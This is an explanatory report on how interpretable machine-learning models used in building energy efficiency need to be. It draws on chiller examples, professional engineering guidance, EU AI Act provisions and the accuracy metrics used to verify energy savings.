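# Interpretability requirements for AI models used in energy-efficiency research and engineering decisions

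## The models, the decisions and what it means to explain an output

Engineers and researchers use machine-learning models to find and reduce wasted energy in buildings and industrial plants. These models are programs that fit a relationship between inputs and outputs to recorded data. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model arrives at its outputs. It matters because people buy equipment, send out technicians and change how plants run based on those outputs. The amount and kind of understanding they need depend on the decision.

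Suppose an office building has a 500-ton water-cooled chiller, which makes cold water for its air conditioning. A ton of cooling removes about 3.5 kW of heat. A model trained on meter and sensor readings from many buildings returns "replace" for this chiller, based on its efficiency of 0.95 kW of electricity per ton. That is inefficient. According to FacilitiesNet, a trade publication for building managers, water-cooled chillers from 20 years ago used 0.75 to 0.85 kW per ton at full load when new, and comparable new machines use under 0.50. At full load, the old chiller draws 475 kW, while a new one would draw less than 250 kW.

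The engineer still has reason to hesitate before replacing the chiller. Replacement means altering pipework and sometimes removing whole walls or ceilings, and it often takes a year or more from the decision, according to Healthcare Facilities Today's *Consider all factors when making decision to replace building chiller*. Dirty heat-transfer surfaces, which call for cleaning, can produce the same figure. Healthcare Facilities Today's *Regular HVAC maintenance practices help improve energy efficiency in chillers* names maintenance as the most important factor in a chiller's efficiency, and one that many managers overlook when considering replacement. A flow meter that reads low can also produce the same figure, because the software calculates the cooling delivered from the water flow and the temperature difference.

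Load also affects which chiller is more efficient. Most schools run their chilled-water plant at part load for the great majority of the year, according to the US Department of Energy's *Schools Chiller Replacement Package* (2022). For air-cooled chillers below 150 tons, it lists two alternative efficiency requirements, both measured as cooling delivered per unit of electricity. A chiller designed to run near full load must reach 10.1 at full load and 13.7 on a part-load average, while one designed for part load must reach 9.7 and 15.8. A model given only full-load ratings would rank two such machines in the wrong order for a school. *Feature-level interpretability in transfer learning-based chiller fault diagnosis* (Chen, Rezgui and colleagues, 2025) also lists the diverse conditions under which chillers run as a difficulty for data-driven models.

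An output of 0.95 is therefore compatible with replacing the chiller, cleaning it, recalibrating a meter or doing nothing. To choose, the engineer needs to know which readings produced the output and what the model compared them with. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable machine learning for building energy management*, reviewed 91 studies that had appeared by June 2022 and similarly concluded that operators with an inefficient chiller need to know the location and cause of the fault and, more importantly, possible remedies.

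### Five uses of a model

A baseline model predicts the energy a site would have used without an efficiency measure. Its inputs are usually the weather, the time of day and week, and the site's meter readings from before the measure was installed. After installation, the analyst runs the model on the new weather, subtracts the metered use from the prediction and reports the difference as the saving. This calculation is the core of measurement and verification, the procedure for estimating and documenting savings, and a contractor's payment may depend on the result. Much the same kind of model is used to forecast the next day's load, and load and power prediction made up 61.5% of the studies that Chen and colleagues reviewed.

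Fault-diagnosis models take in temperatures, pressures, flows, power readings and control signals, and output either "normal" or a named fault, often with a probability. A technician then investigates, or someone dismisses the alarm. *Explainable AI for Chiller Fault-Detection Systems* (2021) studied explanations for such alarms at a Singapore building with six chillers. According to Chen and colleagues, the cases included scaling in the condenser, sensor errors from a pulsating flow, and a false alarm, and only the scaling required work on the chiller itself. *Explainability and transparency of classifiers* (2022) studied air-handling units, the assemblies of fans, filters and coils that condition a building's air, using data from a shopping mall. It displayed the recent history of the relevant readings beside each diagnosis to show how the fault had developed, and seven heating and ventilation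 engineers judged the result.

Retrofit selection starts with data on a building's age, floor area, insulation, glazing and heating system. The model predicts annual energy use or ranks buildings or measures, and an owner or a council decides where to spend the money. *An explainable AI framework for prioritising EPC D-G retrofits* (2026) works from energy performance certificates, the graded energy labels of homes. It sorts local authorities into five groups by heat demand, tenure and scale of delivery, for use in local planning. Readers of such results need separate evidence to conclude that insulating the walls would cut the bill, although it is easy to read a high score for wall insulation that way.

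In plant control, the software uses current temperatures, the weather forecast, electricity prices and occupancy to produce a setpoint or switching command, which the plant can carry out without anyone reading it. Chen and colleagues point out that in most of these systems machine learning supplies only a prediction. Engineers write the objective, such as least energy at acceptable comfort, and an optimiser picks the action, so explaining the controller means explaining the predictor. In deep reinforcement learning, the software learns a control policy by trial and error, and the policy itself needs explaining. Occupants have a stake in this too, because a controller can save energy by making indoor conditions worse for them. Otoo, Lu and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI-driven HVAC control optimisation for enhancing energy efficiency and indoor environmental quality* that better indoor conditions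 often raise energy demand.

A researcher looking for physical relationships gives a model measurements or simulation results, such as the composition and measured conductivity of candidate insulation materials, and wants an equation or a short list of the variables that govern the result. The output then leads to another experiment or a published claim. *From prediction to understanding* (2026), a review of more than 140 publications in materials science, treats opaque models as a risk to scientific rigour. An accurate prediction that nobody can explain may still help a plant operator, but this researcher can use it mainly to screen candidates.

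Research on explanation does not match these needs very closely. Chen and colleagues observe that system operators want an explanation for a fault alarm but usually do not need one for a cooling-load forecast. Yet 75 of the 91 studies in their review dealt with predicting a quantity, and only 13 with classification, which includes fault diagnosis.

### Simulations and trained models

Long before machine learning, engineers could use physics simulation to estimate the savings from a new chiller. EnergyPlus is a widely used simulation program. The user describes the building's shape, walls, windows, schedules and equipment and supplies a year of hourly weather data. At each time step, the program balances the heat entering and leaving the surfaces and air of every zone and calculates the heating or cooling needed to hold the set temperature. Models of the boilers, fans and chillers then calculate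 the fuel and electricity used to meet that load. To test a replacement, the user changes the chiller's performance data and runs the simulation for the year again. Researchers at NREL, the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, took this approach in a study of chiller replacement, applying averages of manufacturers' published performance data to building models with chillers.

To train a model, a developer chooses a flexible mathematical form, supplies past inputs with the recorded outputs, and runs an algorithm that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions are close to the records. The developer doesn't need details of wall constructions or equipment curves, and the finished model produces predictions almost instantly. However, it contains no heat balance unless someone builds one in. *Interpretable data driven models for energy performance assessment in residential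 buildings* (2026) describes simulation as highly interpretable, but notes that its data and computing requirements limit its use on large numbers of buildings.

The trained model is convenient, but it depends on the records. Training data are usually incomplete, as Chen and colleagues note, and after installation the model will be used in conditions that the data did not cover. If the records include no building both before and after a chiller replacement, they provide no direct evidence of what a replacement does. A simulation can also be wrong, for instance because its user guessed the air leakage, but a colleague can find the guess in the input file and change it.

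Many projects combine physics-driven and data-driven models. A surrogate model is a fast model trained to imitate a slower simulation, so it inherits the simulation's assumptions along with its physics. Grey-box models keep a simplified physical structure and fit its unknown values, such as a building's overall rate of heat loss, to measurements. *Interpretable Data-Driven Methods for Building Energy Modelling* (Manfren, 2024) reviews the links between physics-driven models and interpretable data-driven ones.

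### The vocabulary of explanation

A readable model is one whose structure a person can inspect and follow. A small decision tree for the chiller, for example, might flag fouled tubes when the flow reading is normal but the condenser is hotter than its load warrants. The engineer can check each branch against the logbook. A neural network with thousands of internal weights can't be followed this way, so people who want reasons for its outputs apply a separate method after training, which produces a post-hoc explanation. The most common such methods, SHAP and LIME, score how much each input contributed to a prediction. These scores are called feature attributions.

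Chen and colleagues classify interpretability techniques by when they are applied. They call techniques applied during training ante-hoc and those applied afterward post-hoc. Of the 91 papers they reviewed, 40 used ante-hoc techniques and 51 used post-hoc ones. The ante-hoc category includes readable models, but it also includes neural networks that developers have modified with physical knowledge and networks with an attention mechanism, a component that gives some inputs more weight than others. Few people could read through either kind of network. The review presents accuracy and interpretability as a trade-off, although it also reports ante-hoc studies that lost no accuracy.

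Explanations can also be local or global. A local explanation covers one prediction, such as this morning's alarm on this chiller. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour over many predictions, and might show that a high condenser temperature contributes most to the label "fouled" across all the chillers. The technician needs the local explanation, but an engineer deciding whether to install the software may learn more from the global one, which could reveal that the model depends heavily on a sensor that half the buildings lack.

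A model-agnostic method only has to vary a model's inputs and record its outputs, so it works on any model. A model-specific method uses internal parts, such as the gradients of a neural network, which measure how sharply the output responds to a small change in each input. Chen and colleagues explain that all model-agnostic methods are post-hoc (applied after training), but some post-hoc methods are model-specific, such as gradient methods, which work only on neural networks. For an engineer who cannot inspect the inside of a vendor's model, model-agnostic methods may be the only ones available. *A Systematic Review of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Urban Building Energy Modeling* (2025), which covers models of whole districts and cities, makes the same distinctions and reports limited adoption of model-specific methods in that field.

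### Convincing and faithful explanations

If the chiller's flow meter does read low, the machine appears to deliver less cooling than it really does, its kW-per-ton figure rises, and the model returns "replace". One explanation on the screen might be that the chiller is 22 years old and has lost efficiency with age. An engineer will readily accept this, so the explanation has plausibility, which is how convincing it looks to a person. If age carried no weight in the computation, however, the explanation lacks faithfulness, which is agreement with what the model actually computes. Another explanation might list the chilled-water flow reading first. This looks odd, since a flow reading is hardly a reason to buy a chiller, but it is faithful, and it gives the engineer a reason to check the meter before anyone signs an order.

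Arabzadeh and Frank (2025) call faithfulness "fidelity" in *A Four-Dimensional Analysis of Explainable AI in Energy Forecasting*. They use "physical plausibility" for a different property, which is that the model's logic agrees with known physical principles. A faithful explanation can help an engineer by showing that a model is physically implausible.

A faithful explanation does not make the output correct. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) applied LIME to a neural network's energy predictions, one correct and one wrong, for two buildings. Building type and floor area dominated both explanations. Both looked sensible, and an engineer who saw only the explanations could not have identified the wrong prediction. Two buildings are too few to show how often this happens, but they are enough to show that a sensible-looking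 explanation does not prove a result is correct.

### Unsettled terms and limited tools

Chen and colleagues found that authors use different terms for this subject, which makes their studies hard to collect and compare. They distinguish interpretability, the extent to which a person can observe the causal relationship between a model's input and output, from explainability, which concerns the reasons for a prediction and for trusting it. Arabzadeh and Frank instead call a model interpretable if an expert can audit its internal logic directly, and define explainability as the ability to generate reasons afterwards for complex models.

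Researchers classify the attention mechanism inconsistently. Chen and colleagues count it as ante-hoc because it sits inside the model. Arabzadeh and Frank's taxonomy lists the analysis of attention weights under post-hoc methods, but their own table of load-forecasting studies lists attention in one architecture as inherent. *A Future Direction of Machine Learning for Building Energy Management* describes ante-hoc models as interpretable before training, whereas the 2023 review refers to techniques that developers apply during training. *From prediction to understanding* reports conceptual ambiguities in materials science as well. The 2023 finding on terminology therefore still holds, and buyers have to ask whether a vendor's "interpretable" product is a ten-line decision tree or a neural network with a bar chart attached.

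Chen and colleagues also judged that SHAP and LIME give only limited interpretability. LIME's explanations can be unstable, and SHAP is slow on large models. Both methods show whether an input pushed a prediction up or down, but neither can explain a model in depth when its inputs are correlated. The inputs in a chiller plant are nearly always correlated, because outdoor temperature, cooling load and condenser temperature tend to rise on the same afternoons.

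Later reviews find that SHAP is the dominant explanation method but is rarely checked. Arabzadeh and Frank examined 50 forecasting studies published between 2020 and mid-2025. SHAP appeared in 62% of them. Fewer than 15% gave evidence that their explanations were robust, meaning stable when inputs or conditions shift, and only 23% reported how much computation the explanations required. *From prediction to understanding* describes SHAP as the gold standard in materials science and lists how to evaluate and trust explanations among the open questions. *A Systematic Review of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Urban Building Energy Modeling* identifies the amount of computation that post-hoc methods require at city scale as a continuing problem.

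None of this overturns the 2023 judgement, but the support for it is uneven. If a study omits a robustness test, we can't tell whether its explanations would have passed one. Arabzadeh and Frank also excluded work on fault detection, where operators want explanations most, and a single reviewer screened all their papers. *Good practices for documenting AI-based studies on energy and buildings* (2026) reports that many studies of AI in buildings describe their datasets, training and validation inadequately. It also finds significant gaps between experimental studies and deployed systems, so explanations that were reliable in a published experiment may not be reliable in a working plant room.

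## What engineers and the law require before an AI output is used

An engineer who signs and seals a report is responsible for its contents, even if software produced them. US engineers call this duty responsible charge. If a model returns "replace" for a 500-ton chiller and an engineer seals a report recommending a new one, the engineer cannot use the model's output as a defence for that recommendation.

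Responsible charge covers only part of the work described in the previous section. A facility manager who dismisses a fault alarm usually does not seal any engineering documents, and neither does a council that ranks homes for insulation. They may still have obligations to an employer or a client or, in the European Union, under the AI Act.

### Case 24-2

The Board of Ethical Review of the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) publishes opinions on how the NSPE code of ethics applies to particular situations. In its Case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, a client asked an environmental engineer, "Engineer A", for a report on a groundwater contaminant, including an analysis of monitoring data, and for plans to modify groundwater infrastructure at the same site. The mentor who used to review Engineer A's drafts had retired. Engineer A used AI software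 to draft the report and produced the plans with an AI drafting tool that was new to the market and unfamiliar to Engineer A.

Engineer A checked the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles and searching for copied phrases, but gave the plans a cursory review and made some adjustments to suit the site. The client found the report satisfactory apart from minor edits. The plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local regulations required.

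The Board judged the report partly ethical and partly unethical. Engineer A was competent in the subject and had checked the text, so the document remained under the engineer's direction and control. But Engineer A had acted unethically by uploading the client's information without permission and leaving out technical citations. The Board did not object to using the drafting tool for the plans, but it found that Engineer A had acted unethically by sealing the tool's output without maintaining responsible charge.

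NSPE defines responsible charge as active engagement in the engineering process "from conception to completion". Reviewing finished documents without having taken part in the design does not meet this definition. NSPE's Board compared AI software to an engineering intern. The engineer should set guidelines and constraints at the start, and the software's recommendations should be "considered and challenged and the resulting outputs should be understood".

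The Board decided the groundwater case under general rules on competence, public safety and sealed documents, which also apply to an engineer who seals a chiller specification. It drew on earlier opinions about computer-aided drafting and about a CD-ROM advertised as letting anyone design a highway.

Errors in an energy estimate are harder to spot than the misaligned dimension in Case 24-2, which the client noticed on the drawing. An estimated saving of 300 MWh a year looks much the same whether it is right or wrong, so careful reading of the output will not reveal an error. The definition of responsible charge is also hard to apply to a purchased model, because the engineer had no part in training it. But engineers had no part in developing EnergyPlus either, and they seal work that relies on simulations. They have to direct the engineering decision: which measurements go in, which alternatives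 they compare, and what evidence would change the recommendation.

### Three meanings of "understood"

The Board did not define "understood", and an engineer could take the word in three ways.

Understanding the result means knowing what the 0.95 kW per ton measures, which readings it came from and why it would or would not justify a new chiller. Understanding the model's limits means knowing where it works and fails, for instance that its developer trained it only on summer data. Understanding its internal workings means knowing how it turned the readings into the recommendation "replace". Only this last kind of understanding requires a readable model or a faithful post-hoc explanation.

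A person can have one kind of understanding without the others. An engineer can find out whether a chiller is inefficient by measuring it, without ever seeing the model's weights. A software developer who traced every weight might still not know that the flow meter was reading low.

Case 24-2 deals mostly with the software's output. The Board accepted the check of the report's content even though Engineer A did not know the report software's full functionality, including how accurate its text was. The Board did not ask how either program worked. NSPE had come closer to asking for internal workings a year or so earlier, in its *Position Statement No. 03-1774* (2023), which supports transparency in algorithms and data so that users can "understand how decisions are made". But that sentence is about how people should design AI systems, and it does not specify what an engineer should check before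 sealing a document.

### Reproducing an output without AI

North Carolina's Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors set a more demanding standard for its licensees in July 2025. Under its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services*, a licensee who uses AI must oversee all data inputs and "be capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program". Licensees should also be able to fully understand and replicate the results, use only data they have verified, and keep records of inputs, outputs and validation.

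The state's binding rule on responsible charge is older and more general than the guidelines, which are the source of the demand to reproduce an output. *Ethics Program 2026* (2026), a training presentation from the North Carolina Department of Transportation (NCDOT), summarises the rule as requiring full professional knowledge and control of the work and the ability to answer questions about engineering decisions.

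Can anyone meet it for a neural network? Taken literally, yes, if the vendor hands over the weights. A network is a long series of simple sums. Each unit in its first layer computes

h = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b),

where the x's are the inputs, such as flow and temperature, and the w's and b are numbers fixed in training. (Some networks use another function in place of the maximum.) The next layer does the same with the h's. With ten inputs and two layers of 64 units, a network that outputs one number has 4,929 such fixed numbers and needs 4,800 multiplications for each prediction. A spreadsheet can do that. But the spreadsheet would then be a copy of the AI model, which is hardly independent of it, and it would copy the mistakes as well. Given a low flow reading, it would return "replace" again.

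An independent calculation of the same quantity is more useful. In US units, a chiller's cooling output in tons is the water flow in gallons per minute, times the temperature drop of the water in degrees Fahrenheit, divided by 24. Suppose the plant's own meter shows 960 gallons per minute, the water cools by 10 °F, and the chiller is drawing 380 kW:

960 × 10 / 24 = 400 tons, and 380 / 400 = 0.95 kW per ton.

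The engineer then clamps a portable flow meter to the pipe and reads 1,200 gallons per minute:

1,200 × 10 / 24 = 500 tons, and 380 / 500 = 0.76 kW per ton.

If the portable meter is right, the chiller performs about as well as a machine of its age did when new, and the plant's meter needs recalibrating. In that case, the engineer's failure to reproduce the output saves the owner from an unnecessary purchase. The check is useful because it uses a second instrument. Both calculations use the same formula, so an engineer who relied on the plant meter's reading would have got 0.95 by hand. North Carolina's requirement to verify the input data therefore matters as much here as its requirement to reproduce the output.

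Other outputs are harder to check this way. Suppose a neural-network baseline predicts that a building would have used 1,200 MWh without a retrofit, and the meter shows 1,020 MWh, a saving of 180 MWh. An engineer fits a straight line of energy use against outdoor temperature and gets a baseline of 1,170 MWh, a saving of 150 MWh. The baselines differ by 2.5%, but the savings differ by 17%. The guidelines give no tolerance, so it is unclear whether the engineer has reproduced the result. It is also unclear which figure is better, because the network may have picked up a real pattern that a straight line misses. Accuracy tests on held-back data are a better way to decide between the two figures.

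If a fault-diagnosis model gives condenser fouling a probability of 0.87, an engineer cannot derive that number by hand. A technician can inspect the condenser tubes, which confirms or refutes the diagnosis but not the probability. A controller that sends a new setpoint every five minutes produces 288 outputs a day, and an engineer can recompute a sample of them at most.

The guidelines can also be read more mildly. A licensee must be *capable* of reproducing the output, and the later passage on replication includes the words "if necessary". The guidelines also tell licensees not to use AI on projects where they lack established competence. Together, these passages seem to require an engineer who could have done the job without AI and therefore knows what a reasonable answer looks like. For most chiller and retrofit calculations, an engineer can meet that requirement without knowing anything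 about the network's weights. The requirement is harder to meet for models that people buy because they find patterns engineers have no way to calculate.

### Guidance from other engineering bodies

Other bodies mostly ask for less. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024) treats AI as one more software tool, whose outputs licensees should review for completeness, accuracy and consistency with accepted engineering principles. The board considered its existing rules adequate and did not ask anyone to reproduce a result.

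NCEES, the national council of US licensing boards, adopted a position statement in 2025 that falls between the two. NCEES calls for independent checks before anyone implements an AI output, and for verifiable results with documented methods, data sources and assumptions. It also expects licensees to understand what AI can and can't do. Idaho's board sent the statement to its licensees in January 2026 with a letter, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), which notes that Idaho has not adopted the statement into law or rule. In Canada, Alberta's regulator APEGA reminds licensees in its *Guidance for Registrants Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) that their existing professional obligations still apply when they use AI. Engineers Europe's *Advice Note on AI* (2026) likewise holds the engineer responsible for the final decision.

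The most practical guidance is the *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work*, which PEGNL, the engineering regulator in Newfoundland and Labrador, approved in May 2026. Under the guideline, engineers must take reasonable steps to verify an AI tool for the work at hand. At a minimum, they must test it on problems with known correct answers, check how its outputs respond to changes in the inputs, look for conditions in which it fails, and document what they did.

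For the chiller model, a known-answer test would use records of chillers whose faults technicians later confirmed. A sensitivity test needs only the model and one case. Suppose the model stops returning "replace" when the chiller's power use falls below 0.90 kW per ton. At 380 kW and a 10 °F drop, raising the flow reading by 6% from 960 gallons per minute would change the answer. An engineer who knows this will check the flow meter before asking for quotations. Neither test requires access to the model's weights, but the engineer must be able to run the model on inputs he or she chooses, which some vendors may not allow.

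PEGNL also accepts that full verification may be impractical for tools whose internal logic nobody can inspect. For these tools it expects more professional oversight, with an independent review of the output before anyone relies on it. This seems reasonable for the chiller, because an engineer can check the output in an afternoon with a portable meter. It works poorly for a controller that acts every five minutes, because no reviewer can check each output before it takes effect.

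PEGNL may discipline members who do not follow its guidelines, and its complaints committee will look at what evidence of verification and oversight they can produce. If a firm built the model itself, that evidence includes where the data came from and how the firm selected them. PEGNL also lists compliance with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems. A certificate does not replace the tests, because a firm with sound management procedures can still have a model that misjudges chillers.

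None of the texts from North Carolina, Texas, NCEES or PEGNL requires SHAP scores or a readable model. Engineers may still find either useful for deciding which readings to check.

### Which energy systems the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and Annex III lists most of the uses that qualify as high-risk. Point 2, as reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, covers AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

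The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret "heating" narrowly, as district heating or district cooling, in which a central plant serves many buildings through a network of pipes. Under electricity, the draft includes generation, networks, storage and demand response, in which customers shift their consumption to help the grid. A system also falls under point 2 only if a member state has formally identified the organisation using it as a critical entity. The law firm McCann FitzGerald, in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, describes the combined conditions as a narrow gateway.

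The condition that matters most for energy-efficiency software is whether it counts as a safety component. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote the definition in July 2026. A safety component is now a component whose intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or property, or whose failure endangers them. A new paragraph excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of functions such as performance optimisation, service efficiency and automation, but the next paragraph brings back any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

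The Commission has published examples on its *Critical Infrastructure* page:

| Software | High-risk? | The Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdown | Yes | It monitors and supports critical functions |
| Warns a grid control centre of likely outages | No | It is one precaution among several, and the operator decides |
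| Forecasts energy demand to optimise a grid | No | Other systems handle the core safety functions |
| Predicts maintenance needs on gas pipelines | No | Existing safety systems work independently |
| Controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Yes | It has a direct safety function |

Similar systems can fall on either side of the high-risk boundary. Both grid systems at the top of the table detect problems and inform a person, but they are classified differently because of how essential each function is to safe operation. The Commission also does not class forecasts of grid imbalance as high-risk, though it concedes that a malfunction could affect grid stability. The draft guidelines date from May 2026, before the new definition became law, so the Commission may have to revisit such examples.

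Ordinary building software is probably outside point 2. Baseline models, fault detectors for office chillers, retrofit rankings and programs that adjust setpoints are not parts of a district network, and their purpose is to save energy. A faulty ventilation controller in an operating theatre could endanger patients, but it is probably outside point 2 as well, because point 2 does not list hospitals.

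Point 2 also covers data centres, so software that runs the cooling for a designated operator might be high-risk if its failure would endanger people or property. A separate system that shuts equipment down when it overheats would make that classification less likely, because under the draft guidelines assessors should consider backups. AI built into a regulated product, such as the safety control of a gas burner, may be high-risk under a different part of the Act. A public authority that uses a model to decide which households get help with insulation should check another entry in Annex III, on access to essential public services.

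### What the Act asks for high-risk systems

The Act distinguishes the provider, who markets the system after developing it or having it developed, from the deployer, who uses it at work. *Article 13*, in the European Commission's online edition of the amended Act, requires the provider to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The provider's instructions must state the system's tested accuracy and the circumstances that could reduce it. They must also describe the system's ability to provide information that explains its output, but only "where applicable".

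*Article 14* of the same edition, on human oversight, requires the people who oversee a system to be able to understand its relevant capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system safely. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output.

These articles require an understanding of the result and of the tool's limits, but neither requires the provider to disclose the model's internal workings. The words "where applicable" appear to allow a system that offers no explanation of individual outputs. A technical standard may limit this exception. The *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, refers to prEN 18229-1, a draft European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight that was still under development in December 2025.

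Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the part a high-risk system played in those decisions, but it excludes systems under point 2. If such a system restricts a district-heating customer's supply, the customer therefore can't rely on Article 86 to find out why, though other EU law may provide a right to an explanation.

None of these duties applies yet. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, it moved the start date for Annex III systems, including those used in critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives a start date of 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

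Researchers have a broader exemption. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) excludes AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A model that screens insulation materials in a laboratory would normally qualify. The Act also exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions, such as a trial of a new controller on a working district-heating plant.

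Providers and deployers of any AI system, high-risk or not, including commercial building software, must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, although the Omnibus removed any need to guarantee a particular level. An energy-services company that uses a fault-diagnosis model in an EU office building therefore has to help its technicians learn about the system, but Articles 13 and 14 probably give it no right to an explanation of the model's alarms, now or after December 2027.

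## When testing a model's accuracy is enough

Measurement and verification is the strongest case for doing without explanations, because a baseline model predicts an amount of energy that can be checked against a meter, and the person who pays for savings mainly needs that amount to be right. An engineer can find out whether a neural network or a straight line predicts better without looking inside either model. The engineer trains both on one past year, gives them the weather for the next year, and compares their predictions with that year's meter readings, which were not used in training.

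### From a prediction to a saving

No meter can record a saving, because a saving is energy that the building did not use. Analysts estimate it instead, often under the International Performance Measurement and Verification Protocol (IPMVP), a framework that owners and contractors can write into their contracts. The Efficiency Valuation Organization's *IPMVP Core Concepts*, in a working copy for public comment, defines the saving as

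avoided energy = adjusted baseline − metered use ± non-routine adjustments.

The adjusted baseline is the baseline model's prediction for the period after installation. Analysts usually fit the model to whole years of data so that no season counts too heavily. The last term corrects for changes that the model does not cover, such as the arrival of a new tenant.

Suppose an office gets new controls. The model predicts that the office would have used 1,000 MWh over the next year without them, and the meter shows 940 MWh, so the estimated saving is 60 MWh. If the prediction is 20 MWh too high, the true saving is only 40 MWh. An error of 2% in the prediction then accounts for a third of the estimated saving. The same error would account for only a tenth of an estimated saving of 200 MWh, while an error of 6% would account for all of the 60 MWh.

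For this reason, the protocol's rule of thumb is that savings should exceed 10% of baseline use if the analyst has only monthly bills. According to the protocol, hourly data and more advanced models may make it possible to verify smaller savings. The draft *M&V Guidelines* version 5.0 (Rockwell, Walker and colleagues, 2024), written for the US Federal Energy Management Program (FEMP), reserves the whole-building method for savings above about 10% to 15%, so the office's 6% saving would not qualify.

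### Three measures of accuracy

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL), a US government research centre, has drafted guidance for people who submit whole-building savings claims. LBNL (2019) uses three measures of how well a model fits. In the formulas, yᵢ is the metered use in interval i (an hour, a day or a month), ŷᵢ is the prediction for that interval, ȳ is the average metered use and n is the number of intervals.

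CV(RMSE) = 100 × √[Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / n] / ȳ

The coefficient of variation of the root mean squared error gives the typical size of a model's prediction errors as a percentage of average energy use. Because the formula squares each error, overestimates and underestimates cannot cancel out, and large errors count for more.

NMBE = 100 × [Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ) / n] / ȳ

The normalised mean bias error (NMBE) is the percentage error in the total, so high and low misses cancel. A negative NMBE means that the model predicted too much, which inflates the estimated saving. The office model that predicted 1,000 MWh when the right figure was 980 MWh has an NMBE of about −2%.

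R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

R-squared is the share of the variation in energy use that the model accounts for. A value of 1 means a perfect fit.

LBNL works through twelve months of data in which the two worst predictions miss by about 6%, one too high and one too low. The CV(RMSE) is 3.2% and the NMBE is just under 0.5%. LBNL reports an R² of 0.73, but the formula above gives 0.71, because LBNL divides by 12 in one part of its calculation and by 11 in another. The difference matters mainly because both values are close to LBNL's suggested minimum of 0.7.

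A low R² does not always mean poor predictions, either. In another of LBNL's examples, a monthly model has a CV(RMSE) of only 3.7% but an R² of 0.21. R² compares the model's errors with the variation in the building's energy use, so small errors can still produce a low R² if use is nearly the same every month.

### What the guidance asks for

LBNL suggests that a baseline model should have an R² above 0.7, a CV(RMSE) below 25% and an NMBE below 0.5%. An analyst whose model misses any of these limits should justify using it.

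Under the documentation rules, the analyst should state the model's mathematical form, its inputs and their sources, the treatment of missing and outlying data, the name and version of the software, and whether anyone has validated the tool. The claim should also include plots of predicted and metered use and a description of any unusual events in the building. LBNL gives "artificial neural network" as one example of a mathematical form, so it clearly did not mean to exclude opaque models. For programmes that report many projects together, it suggests giving a third party enough data and software to replicate the results.

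IPMVP also accepts many kinds of model. Its transparency principle calls for full disclosure of data, algorithms, software and assumptions, so that an outside reviewer can understand how the analysis followed the agreed plan. A reviewer can check this without understanding how the model turns a temperature into a prediction. Analysts must also report all coefficients, constants and other model terms. A straight line has only two, but a model made of several hundred decision trees needs a large file, which a reviewer could run but would learn little from reading. A vendor that keeps its algorithm secret would have difficulty meeting this requirement.

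The FEMP draft describes regression models, which express energy use as an equation with a few inputs, and requires analysts to show that the models are statistically valid. It does not require the equation to be readable. FEMP's *ESPC Measurement and Verification Plan Resources* (2025) lists version 5.0 as its latest guidelines.

ASHRAE, the engineering society for heating and air conditioning, comes closest to preferring readable models. The whole-building models it recommends in Guideline 14-2023 range from a constant to a linear equation with several inputs, and an engineer can follow all of them on paper. But in an October 2025 addendum, ASHRAE describes conformance with its guidelines as completely voluntary and says that a guideline may cover areas where several approaches are possible (ASHRAE, 2025).

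LBNL, IPMVP and FEMP therefore call for documented performance but do not require a readable model. The weakness in their approach is the data used to measure that performance. LBNL applies its limits to the baseline period, the same period used to fit the model. A straight line fitted by ordinary least squares with a constant term has an NMBE of exactly zero on those data, however badly it predicts the following year. A flexible model can nearly memorise the baseline year and score well on all three measures.

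When asked about this problem, the Efficiency Valuation Organization, which publishes IPMVP, replied that analysts should calculate R² and CV(RMSE) on the training data as a minimum. It said that these checks come from ordinary regression and that IPMVP has no criteria yet for tests on unseen data. It encouraged people who use machine learning to run such tests anyway, but the compulsory checks are still weakest for machine-learning models, which need checking most.

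### A readable and an opaque model on the same buildings

In *Assessment of Automated Measurement and Verification (M&V) Methods*, Granderson, Touzani and colleagues (2015) tested how well ten models predicted buildings' electricity use. They collected data from 537 commercial buildings with no known major efficiency measures, 441 of which had enough data for the test. They trained the models on one year of data and compared their predictions for the next year with meter readings the models had not seen. They could score a vendor's model this way without knowing its algorithm.

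One of the ten models was the time-of-week-and-temperature model, a regression that adds two effects. The first is a typical load for each time of the week, and the second is the change in load with outdoor temperature, modeled as a series of connected straight lines. An engineer can plot both effects and compare them with the building's schedule.

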